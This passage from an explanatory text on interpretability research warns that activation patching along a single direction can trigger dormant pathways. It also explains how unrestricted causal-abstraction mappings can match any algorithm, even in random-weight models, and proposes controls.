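This v would also make a perfect probe, because ordinary activations differ only in the first number. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output, since that search tends to find such combinations. The simplest check is to copy the whole activation as well. If copying a single direction changes the output but copying the whole activation doesn't, the single-direction copy has probably activated something that is normally dormant.

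Some researchers go further and use causal abstraction, which looks for a mapping between the activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm, such as "check the condition, then choose the format". They change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the activations, and test whether the two outputs still agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping may be. In one experiment, they achieved perfect agreement on a language task with models whose weights were still random.

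A match found with an unrestricted mapping is therefore very weak evidence about the model. For the refund rule, the researcher should keep the mapping linear, fit it on some rules and test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy matches "check the condition, then choose the format" just as well, the mapping produced the match that the researcher meant to attribute to the model.
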